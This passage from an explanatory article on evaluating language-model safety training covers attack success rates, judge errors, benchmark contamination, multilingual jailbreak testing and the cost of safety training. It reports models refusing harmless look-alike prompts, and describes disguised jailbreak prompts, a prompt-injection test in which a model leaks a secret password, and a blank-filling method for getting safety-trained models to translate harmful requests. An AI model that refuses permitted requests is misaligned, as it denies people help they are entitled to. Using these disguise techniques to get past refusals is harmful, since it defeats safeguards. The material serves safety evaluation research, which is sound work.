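1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) = 0.057

The fall is therefore 15 points, give or take about 6. But because both models answered the same prompts, the right comparison is a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Suppose both gave harmful answers to 40 prompts, the base model alone to 80, and the chat variant alone to 20. If the models were equally safe, these 100 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and the chance of a split as uneven as 80 to 20 would be about one in a billion. Pairing also narrows the margin of error to about 4.7 points.

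The paired counts also show that post-training turned a harmless answer into a harmful one on 20 prompts, which can't be seen from the two ASRs alone. In this example, the base model had answered all 20 prompts incoherently, so the chat variant gained the ability to help with them without learning to refuse.

These margins assume that the prompts are independent of each other, but benchmark prompts often aren't. For example, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 prompts in the popular AdvBench set ask for bomb-making instructions. The real uncertainty on such a set is larger than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out errors in labelling the answers and differences between repeated training runs.

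### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers often average several benchmarks into one safety score, although the benchmarks test different things. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and the benchmark by Souly and colleagues are collections of harmful requests. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a test set for classifiers that detect harm and refusals, and developers have since used its prompts to test chat models. The table compares these three benchmarks with three other common ones.

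| Benchmark | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful tasks, 110 of which include images | Whether the model carries out the task |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests with answers that can be checked | How useful the answer would be to someone planning harm |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 plain and adversarial prompts, some harmful | For chat models, usually whether the response to a harmful prompt is harmful |
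| Do-Not-Answer | Requests that a responsible model should decline, such as writing emails to spread false rumours | Whether the response is safe |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups | Whether the text that follows is toxic |
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, some of which the passage doesn't settle | Whether the model relies on a stereotype |

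ToxiGen and BBQ are easier to use fairly with a base model, because it can continue a text or rank options even if it can't hold a conversation. Tests of refusal need either a prompt that gets the base model to answer or harmful requests rewritten as unfinished texts, which Maini and colleagues used in their experiments.

A single benchmark can combine several kinds of harm. Of HarmBench's 400 text-only tasks, 200 are self-contained harmful requests, 100 come with supporting text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. A developer could lower a model's attack success rate by stopping it from reciting copyrighted text, without changing how it responds to questions about weapons.

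An average across benchmarks can hide much higher failure rates on individual ones. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a fine-tuned model had an average ASR of 22.5% on nine tests, with results ranging from 3.7% to 66.3%. Another model averaged 9.7%. More than half of the gap between these averages came from a single test, on which the two models scored 66.3% and 6.0%. Much of the second model's advantage was therefore on one kind of prompt, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that it was moderately safer in general.

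Some prompts labelled harmful are not, so a high ASR can also mean that a model gave reasonable help. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that a large study of attacks on language models had classed as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Souly and colleagues found questions in other sets that no model could answer, such as a request for a cancer diagnosis that didn't describe the symptoms. A chat variant trained to refuse fewer reasonable questions could look less safe on prompts like these.

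### How testers decide whether an answer is harmful

People can't read thousands of answers from every checkpoint, so software labels most of them. The simplest method, keyword matching, looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack, including a base model's incoherent answers. In the worked example, it would count the 200 incoherent answers along with the 120 harmful ones, raising the base model's ASR to 80%. The same 400 answers can give an ASR of 30%, 60% or 80%, depending only on how the testers treat incoherent text.

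Judge models are language models used to assess whether an answer is harmful, usually given the request as well. Souly and colleagues compared keyword matching and several judges with ratings from five people, who scored 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 by how much the model had helped with a harmful request. The prompts used various methods to get around refusals. In the table, a positive bias means the method overstated harm on average.

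| Method | Bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with a general harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.08 |

Keyword matching also tended to rank the ways of getting around refusals in the wrong order. The StrongREJECT judge does better partly because it considers the quality of an answer:

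score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse and gets 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or 0.625. Refusals and complete nonsense both score 0. The score is a sensible measure of how much help an attacker receives, but a low score doesn't show whether the model refused or was unable to help, which is a problem when testing base models. Testers can separate the two by reporting refusals on their own.

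More recent evidence on judges appears to conflict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers. On 400 answers that included refusals, the StrongREJECT judge agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, agreed most often, at 92.3%, but its developers also created this dataset.

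*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did only slightly better than guessing. It compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers that four open-weight models gave to direct requests and several kinds of adversarial prompt. On a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests.

But people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left many answers that the other judge had wrongly flagged. The result is evidence about difficult cases, not about a judge's accuracy across a whole benchmark. Mu's result is probably a better guide when most answers either refuse or clearly comply. But Mu also found weaknesses on a second set of 330 answers, which contained no refusals. The JailbreakBench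 judge agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 78%, because only 73 were successful attacks. More than a third of the answers the JailbreakBench judge flagged were not successful attacks.

A judge's false alarms matter most when testers make many attempts and count a single flagged answer as success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for them by multiplying each ASR by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. After this correction, the attack with the highest reported ASR in one comparison had the lowest. The choice of judge can also change a measured gain, as it did for Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward.

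None of this shows how well judges handle base models. Souly and colleagues and Mu used only answers from chat models, which seldom ramble or drift into another document. A person comparing a base model with its chat variant should therefore label a sample of answers from each. Chouldechova and colleagues show why one overall accuracy figure isn't enough. If a is the true attack success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the expected result is:

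measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

The human check in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, gives realistic values for t and f. Its judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed three of 186 unsafe ones. If a judge with these error rates labelled the answers in the worked example, the true rates of 30% and 15% would appear as about 39% and 26%. The measured fall would be 13 points instead of 15, and the relative reduction 32% instead of 50%. Because the judge errs mostly by flagging safe answers, *SARSteer* argues that its measured safety improvement is, if anything, an underestimate. This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after the safety method is applied.

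Two equally safe models can get different measured ASRs if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. Something similar could easily happen with a base model and its chat variant, because the chat variant often mentions the harmful topic while explaining why it won't help.

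Human labels also depend on what counts as harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its labellers to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, whereas StrongREJECT gives a useless attempt little or no credit. A weak base model that complies but gets everything wrong would look dangerous by the first standard and safe by the second. Labellers also disagree when they share a standard. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, *WildGuard*'s annotators reached 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

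### Decoding settings and system prompts

Mazeika and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Kim and Kim all used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. This makes results easier to reproduce but can miss occasional failures. If each answer to a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

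With p at 1%, a single try will almost always look safe, but 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Testers must therefore give both models the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on the 160 prompts they had examined for harmfulness. They took 50 answers to each prompt at a highly random setting and counted a prompt as a success if any answer was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) was 83%, whereas the original study had reported 31% from one answer per prompt. The two studies used slightly different judges, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra tries. In a separate experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, ASR from single answers stayed near 20% over most randomness settings, while ASR from repeated tries rose as the answers became more random.

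A fair comparison also needs a common limit on response length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model may write could shift ASR by up to 30% when testers used keyword matching. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens. A common limit is especially important for base models because they often keep writing after they have answered, which gives them more chances to produce something a judge will flag.

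The effects of a system prompt can be mistaken for the effects of training. Lin and colleagues tested chat variants with the system prompts their developers recommended, which is reasonable for judging a product. But if such a prompt contains safety instructions and the base model gets none, the measured gain combines the effects of the prompt and the training. The prompt's share could be large, since URIAL's prompt made base models far safer without any training. Testing both models with and without the same instructions would separate the two effects.

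### Test prompts in the training data

A chat variant may refuse a test prompt because it saw that prompt, or a very similar one, during training. This contamination usually exaggerates the measured safety gain, since the base model is less likely to have seen the prompt paired with a refusal. To limit it, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 HarmBench tasks for development and kept 410 for testing. They forbid developers from tuning on the test tasks or reworded versions of them.

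Removing one benchmark from the training data may not be enough, because benchmarks share prompts. About a tenth of StrongREJECT's prompts come from AdvBench and another tenth from DAN, an older set of questions written by a language model. A model trained on AdvBench has therefore been trained on part of StrongREJECT. Ordinary conversations can also contain test prompts, as the Tülu 3 team found with WildChat.

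Training and test data can overlap even when no prompt appears in both, as in WildJailbreak, where both sets of prompts came from the same process. A model trained against a judge gains a similar advantage when the same judge is used to test it. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier studies had evaluated their methods on the metric they had optimised.

With a fully open release, outsiders can search the training data for exact or reworded copies of the benchmark prompts. With an open-weight release, they can write new prompts about the same kinds of harm and compare the results with the published score. If the chat variant does much worse on equally difficult new prompts, it has probably learned the benchmark better than the underlying behaviour.

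### Do safety scores just measure capability?

Another criticism of safety benchmarks is that many of their scores rise with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more knowledgeable model.

Llama 2 supports this charge on TruthfulQA, where the 70-billion-parameter base model scored well above the 7-billion-parameter one, although neither had safety training. The larger model was slightly worse on ToxiGen, however. In the ratings by Lin and colleagues, the larger model was more helpful than the smaller one with a bare template (3.70 against 3.05), but no safer on harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and found that resistance to attacks did not depend on model size, though size is only a rough measure of capability.

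The charge therefore seems strongest for tests in which the safe answer is also the correct one, such as TruthfulQA and the BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage. It is weaker for tests of refusal. On StrongREJECT, greater capability can make a model look less safe, because a better answer gets a higher harm score when the model doesn't refuse.

Safety depends partly on capability. A model has to understand a disguised request before it can recognise the harm in it, so a test that removed every effect of capability would miss part of what makes a model safe.

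The most direct test of whether better general ability explains a chat model's safety gain is to compare it with a control trained from the same base model on the same general examples, but without the safety data. In Tülu 3, adding the safety data raised the safety score but barely changed the average of the other tests, so better general ability can't explain much of that gain. A comparison with the raw base model can't separate gains in safety from gains in general ability, because post-training changes both how well a model answers and what it refuses.

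## How large are the safety gains that open releases report?

In three open releases with detailed safety results, the size of the safety gain depends on which model is used for comparison. K2-Chat's share of safe responses is on average 26 percentage points higher than that of a chat model without its safety training. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 19 points higher on safety than its first chat checkpoint, but its developers give no score for the base model. Researchers at ETH Zurich cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Apertus-8B, a fully open Swiss model, from about 10% in the official chat variant to about 1%. Compared with the base model instead, the gain is larger on one test and much smaller on another.

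### K2-Chat

K2-Chat comes from K2 Diamond, a 65-billion-parameter base model that Liu and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The chat model's safety data covers the same three kinds of request as WildJailbreak. Six expert annotators wrote about 1,200 openly harmful prompts, using a list of more than 120 kinds of harm. A team of 54 outsourced annotators then wrote another 50,000 with help from language models. Liu and colleagues added nine public datasets, listed as having about 413,000 entries in total, and used published methods to disguise harmful prompts. Annotators also wrote 33,893 harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A filter removed 19,391 entries that meant nearly the same thing as others.

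A GPT model wrote the answers. Its instructions included the type of risk in each prompt and whether the prompt was openly harmful, covertly harmful or harmless, so it did not have to infer when to refuse. This resembles Llama 2-Chat's safety context distillation.

Liu and colleagues label the comparison model only "w/o Safety". It was a chat model rather than the raw base, because it answered requests as an assistant would, such as by supplying templates when a user asked for emails to spread false rumours. Its exact training is less clear. The first version of K2-Chat was trained on more than four million general examples and 2,410 examples about safety and cultural norms. If the comparison model came from that version, the results show the effect of adding a large safety set to a very small one. The general data probably did little to teach it to refuse, since OpenHermes 2.5, which supplied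 about a million examples, leaves out refusals by OpenAI's models.

The table shows the percentage of safe responses on eight of the 17 test sets.

| Test | Without safety SFT | With safety SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | 3.2 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| HarmBench | 20.5 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| Common misconceptions | 41.0 | 76.2 | 35.3 |
| AdvBench | 52.1 | 81.7 | 29.6 |
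| Controversial topics | 47.5 | 70.0 | 22.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 67.9 | 87.7 | 19.7 |
| Prompt injection | 54.6 | 56.6 | 2.0 |
| Physical safety, harmless prompts | 96.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all 17 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 26.0 |

The average share of unsafe responses fell from 48.5% in the comparison model to 22.5% in K2-Chat, a drop of 26 points. Tülu 3's safety data produced a smaller gain, 18 points, on a different set of tests. But Tülu 3 started from a higher score, and its data closed 73% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 54% for K2-Chat. K2-Chat's gain was large partly because the comparison model was so unsafe. Even after safety training, K2-Chat responded unsafely to more than a third of HarmBench prompts and more than 40% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

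Prompt injection scores hardly improved because the test measures a different skill. The developer's system prompt contains a secret or a rule, and the user tries to get around it. In one example, the system prompt gave the model a computer password to keep secret, but the model without safety training included it in its directions for logging in. To pass, a model must put the developer's instructions above the user's, and examples of refusing harmful topics don't teach that. With 569 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the two-point gain could easily be chance.

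The average counts every test set equally, so the controversial-topics set, with 40 prompts, counts as much as the cyberattack set, with 1,000. Because the controversial-topics set is so small, its gain of 22.5 points has a margin of error of about 21. The average also includes 100 harmless prompts on which the comparison model already scored 96%, leaving almost no room for a gain.

Some of the tests also overlap with the training data. Do-Not-Answer supplied most of the safety examples for the first version of K2-Chat, and some of the disguised training prompts contained questions from AdvBench. Four of the six kinds of disguise in the tests also appear in the training data, and on those four the average share of safe responses rose from 57.6% to 89.8%. On the other two, it rose from 45.2% to 69.0%. The training therefore also helped with kinds of disguise it hadn't included, but it removed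 less than half of the unsafe responses to them, compared with three quarters for the kinds it had.

To prevent over-refusal, Liu and colleagues collected nearly 34,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they report results on only 100 harmless prompts, all about physical safety. It therefore isn't possible to tell from these results how much of the 26-point gain came from recognising harm and how much from refusing more often.

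### Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

Ettinger and colleagues report an average safety score for every post-training stage of the Olmo 3 Think models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they also report results on harmful and harmless disguised prompts from WildJailbreak. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, average safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
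| Think 32B, average safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Think 32B, harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused (%) | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| Think 32B, harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered (%) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

The first column is the SFT checkpoint, and the base models' results cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, not safety. The published scores therefore show how safety changed after SFT, but not how much safer the model became than its base. Ettinger and colleagues also give no score for a model trained without the safety data.

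The closest thing to such a control is OpenThinker3 7B, another reasoning model, whose training dataset also supplied much of Olmo 3 Think's mathematics, science and coding data. OpenThinker3 7B scored 31.6 on the same safety tests, about 34 points below Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT. This gap is only a rough indication of what Olmo's safety data may have contributed, because the two models started from different base models and their general data also differed.

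Olmo's refusal rate in the WildJailbreak row is surprisingly low. Its SFT mix included about 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts, yet the first 32-billion-parameter chat checkpoint refused fewer than one in five disguised harmful requests. In the dataset's original paper, Llama 2 7B answered only 1.7% of such requests after training on WildJailbreak. The answers in the training data may explain the difference. For Olmo 3 Think, DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers, with reasoning, to replace the GPT-3.5 originals. If R1 complied with some of the disguised requests, Olmo would have learned to do the same. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 63.6 on average safety, close to the 64.8 of Olmo's SFT checkpoint.

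DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average safety score by half a point. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on 14 tests, but none of those was a safety test, so readers can't tell whether a gain this small is just variation between runs.

The largest gain came from continuing reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300 steps on the same data to make Olmo 3.1. Average safety rose by 14.8 points, and refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose by 46 points. They don't discuss the safety gains, but they describe gains in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and say that most other results stayed largely the same.

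The RL data included nothing labelled as safety data, so the cause of the rise is unknown. The model became somewhat more willing to refuse in general, since it also refused about 7% more of the harmless prompts. But if that were the only change, it would have refused far more harmless prompts. The model must also have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, perhaps because it reasoned more carefully about what the user wanted.

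A high average safety score can hide a tendency to refuse harmless prompts. K2-V2 Instruct, a newer model from the project behind K2-Chat, had the highest average in the 32-billion-parameter comparison, at 88.5. It refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Olmo 3.1 has a lower average but is much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

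### How MSafeTemp multiplies safety prompts

K2-Chat and Olmo 3 learned to refuse mainly from English prompts. Translating those prompts is hard because a language model trained for safety often refuses to translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids these refusals by removing the harmful part before translation.

A language model finds the few words that make a prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled blank. The shoplifting question, for example, might become "How can I ____ from a grocery store without getting caught?", with a label that marks the blank as a kind of theft. A second model checks that the template still makes sense. The first model can then translate the template without refusing, since nothing harmful is left, and fill the blanks directly in the new language. Each template also gets two paraphrases, and each of the three versions gets about five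 sets of words, so one English prompt can produce up to 15 harmful prompts per language.

Filling the same blanks with innocent words produces a similar but harmless prompt. For example, the shoplifting template could become a question about ordering a surprise cake. A third set of prompts uses local names, such as those of groups, institutions or historical events, from a "cultural card" that a model writes for each language.

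The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, has two parts. The training part expands 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The team set aside 500 of the original prompts, and every prompt derived from them, for testing. The test-only part expands 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as subject, because the HarmBench prompts are direct requests while almost all the WildGuardMix prompts are disguised.

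Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 assessments in 11 languages. They rated the prompts' wording 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Some refusals of prompts labeled harmless may therefore be correct.

### Apertus, Olmo and Llama before and after

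The team fine-tuned several models on about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 helpful answers to harmless prompts, and 1.85 million general examples. The general examples came from the Olmo 3 post-training data, from which the team had removed answers that opened with a refusal. For Llama and Olmo, the team used a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions.

DPO followed, using answers the fine-tuned model had written. A harmful prompt produced a training pair only if the model sometimes refused it and sometimes complied. After SFT the model rarely complied, so only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus came from harmful prompts. The rest taught the model to prefer a helpful answer over a needless refusal.

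The table shows percentages averaged over all languages, and lower is better. "Official" means the developer's own chat variant.

| Model | HarmBench ASR | WildGuard ASR | Harmless HarmBench look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, base | 14.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Base, then SFT | 3.3 | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Base, then SFT and DPO | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B, official | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
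| Official, then SFT | 3.0 | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| Official, then SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, official | 21.5 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Official, then SFT | 4.3 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Official, then SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official | 15.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Official, then SFT | 1.7 | 0.7 | 14.1 |
| Official, then SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

On WildGuard, the official Apertus chat variant appears to be more than three times as dangerous as its base model, but the base model's scores are unreliable. *How I Aligned Your Model* marks all of the base model's scores on these two tests with a dagger in its main results. In an appendix, the dagger marks averages that include at least one group of prompts with fewer than 30 scored responses, and the base model's 3.1% is still marked there.

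The team scored so few responses because it discards empty replies, endless repetition and copies of the prompt before judging. On several other tests, it could score fewer than half of the Apertus base model's replies. Each language also counts equally in the average. If the base model gave only a dozen usable replies in one language and none was harmful, that language would lower the average as much as one with thousands of scored replies.

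The English results look very different. On WildGuard, the ASR was 8.7% for the base model and 5.0% for the official chat variant, though the margins of error overlap. On HarmBench, it clearly improved, from 15.6% to 5.5%. The official variant also did far better on a multilingual test of toxic text, scoring 4.7 compared with 45.9 for the base model. The official training almost certainly made Apertus safer, and the apparent increase in danger on WildGuard probably comes from how the test handles a model that often fails to reply.

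The fine-tuned models ended up about equally safe whether training started from the base model or the official variant. Both reached 0.5% on WildGuard, which is 2.6 points better than the base model and 10.0 points better than the official variant.

The team did not train a control on the general data alone, so the drop from the base model's score includes the effect of learning to converse. The team also trained models on only the safety data. With the Apertus base model, this gave an ASR of 3.0% on HarmBench and 1.9% on WildGuard after SFT, slightly lower than with the full mix. The general examples therefore don't seem necessary for the safety gain.

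For Olmo, SFT lowered the attack success rate (ASR) but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 2.7% to more than a quarter. DPO reversed only part of that increase. For Llama and Apertus, DPO brought these refusals back close to the official variant's level or below it. The training appears to have worked about equally well for all three models if only ASR is considered.

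HarmBench includes 16 languages that were not in the training data, so it can show whether the models learned to refuse in general or only in particular languages. On prompts translated into those languages, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. The final rates in the training languages were 1.1%, 2.8% and 2.0%, so most of the gain carried over to the languages outside the training data.

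The safety gains did not carry over to every language. Apertus's attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not in the training data. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. Olmo may have had a low ASR before the training because it couldn't write a useful answer in Amharic, then learned enough to answer but not enough to refuse. The team doesn't test this explanation.

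The size of these gains also depends on the judge. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B labelled the test responses, and a closely related model had checked the training answers and chosen the DPO pairs. To see whether this mattered, the team had two Meta models relabel 5,000 of the responses from Apertus and Llama. Their agreement with the original judge on harmful prompts was only moderate (0.40 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect), mainly because the original judge also counted partly compliant answers as unsafe. But all three judges rated the final models as clearly safer than the official variants. ASR was 8.4 to 13.7 points lower according to the original judge and 6.5 to 17.0 points lower according to the other two.

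### What English-only testing misses

The team also tested eight official chat models without training them further. The table shows ASR as a percentage. The last column gives results for HarmBench requests in languages other than English, with local names and an added disguise.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated | HarmBench, disguised |
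|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 30.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 24.6 |

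On the English HarmBench prompts, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is one of the safest models in the group and Llama 3.3 70B is the least safe. When the prompts are translated, Olmo has the highest attack success rate, more than twice Llama's. An English-only comparison would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order for most of the 60 languages.

Olmo's ASR was zero on the English prompts, but with only 200 prompts, its true ASR in English could be as high as about 1.5%. That is still far below 13.7%. The template method doesn't explain the gap either, because Olmo's ASR was 0.2% when the team filled the same templates in English.

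Olmo's ASR was between 2% and 4% in French, Spanish, Chinese and German, but above 24% in Albanian, Bengali and Greek. It was not highest in the languages with the least text online, such as Amharic, where it was 7.8%. The smaller Olmo 3 7B shows the same pattern more strongly, with 38.6% in Korean and 4.1% in Welsh. A model is probably most dangerous in languages where it can give useful answers but was trained on few refusals. In a language it handles poorly, it may seem safe because, like a base model, it fails to give useful answers.

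Some models are as safe, or nearly as safe, in other languages as in English. Qwen3.5-27B's attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 1% on every test in the table, and Llama was more vulnerable in English than in translation. Gemma 4 did better in translation on HarmBench but worse on WildGuard. GPT-OSS-20B also had a very low ASR, but it refused 32% of the harmless prompts that resemble HarmBench's, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. Model size doesn't predict the gap, since Apertus-70B did worse in translation than Apertus-8B on both tests.

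When the team replaced general terms with local names and kept the rest of the template fixed, ASR stayed about the same: 11.2% and 13.1% for Apertus-8B, and 14.0% and 13.3% for Olmo. But fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind of term succeeded with both. *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that local names expose failures that translation alone would miss. That may be true, but any change of words might have done the same. Most of the templates that produced an unsafe answer did so with only some of their general terms, so two sets of general terms might also have succeeded on different requests.

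This sensitivity to wording also means that testing one version of each request finds only some of a model's failures. Each of the 200 HarmBench requests had about 870 translated versions, and Olmo gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of every request. Qwen3.5-27B did so for 42.5% of requests. Its failures were concentrated on fewer requests than they would have been if spread evenly, which should make them easier to find and fix. With an even spread, an ASR of 0.4% over 870 tries would have produced at least one failure for about 97% of requests.

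The results for Apertus 1.5 show that translation is only one of the gaps. Its attack success rate on translated HarmBench prompts was 1.9%, compared with 10.1% for the earlier Apertus-8B. When the team also disguised the prompts, the rates were 24.6% for Apertus 1.5 and 31.8% for Apertus-8B. The newer version therefore improved more on direct requests than on disguised ones.

English-only tests can also miss changes between stages of training. On WildGuard, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct had an ASR of 0.0% in English and 5.6% across all languages. The official model, trained further with DPO and RL, had an ASR of 2.2% in English and 15.1% across all languages. It also refused far fewer harmless prompts, so the later stages seem to have made it more willing to answer in general, with a much larger effect on harmful requests outside English than on those in English. The MSafeTemp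 training then lowered the official model's ASR on HarmBench from 1.3% to 0.3% in English, and by 18.6 points across all languages.

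## What does safety training cost in capability and in refused harmless requests?

Safety training can make a model worse in two ways. It can lower scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues define the tax on reasoning as the fall in a model's reasoning score J when safety training changes its parameters from θ₀ to θ:

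tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if J(θ) is lower than J(θ₀), and zero otherwise

This definition leaves out over-refusal, which needs a separate test. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both capability loss and over-refusal in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The table shows percentages, and higher is better.

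| Safety data | Safe responses, three tests | Reasoning, four tests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 57.8 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 18.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 | 40.7 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4 | 21.1 | 81.2 |

R1-ACT reduced reasoning accuracy about twice as much as STAR-1 but caused far fewer needless refusals, so a developer choosing between the two datasets would need to check both effects. The safety column leaves out a fourth test, BeaverTails, on which the R1-ACT model still gave harmful answers 40.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for DirectRefusal.

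### The safety tax in reasoning models

The best-known evidence for a large tax comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They used SFT to train all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a finished reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs, with no general examples mixed in. One set of examples was DirectRefusal, which they built themselves and in which the reasoning before every refusal is just "I should not answer this question!" The other set came from SafeChain, whose reasoning is long and varies by request.

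| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal, which took ten minutes on eight GPUs, removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by seven points. SafeChain's ten-point drop on AIME could be chance, since the test has only 30 questions and the drop amounts to three answers. The drop on MATH-500 after DirectRefusal is much too large to be chance.

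Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models fit this conclusion less well. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points, yet the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the loss in reasoning can't simply be a result of the model becoming safer. On a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

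### What might cause the loss

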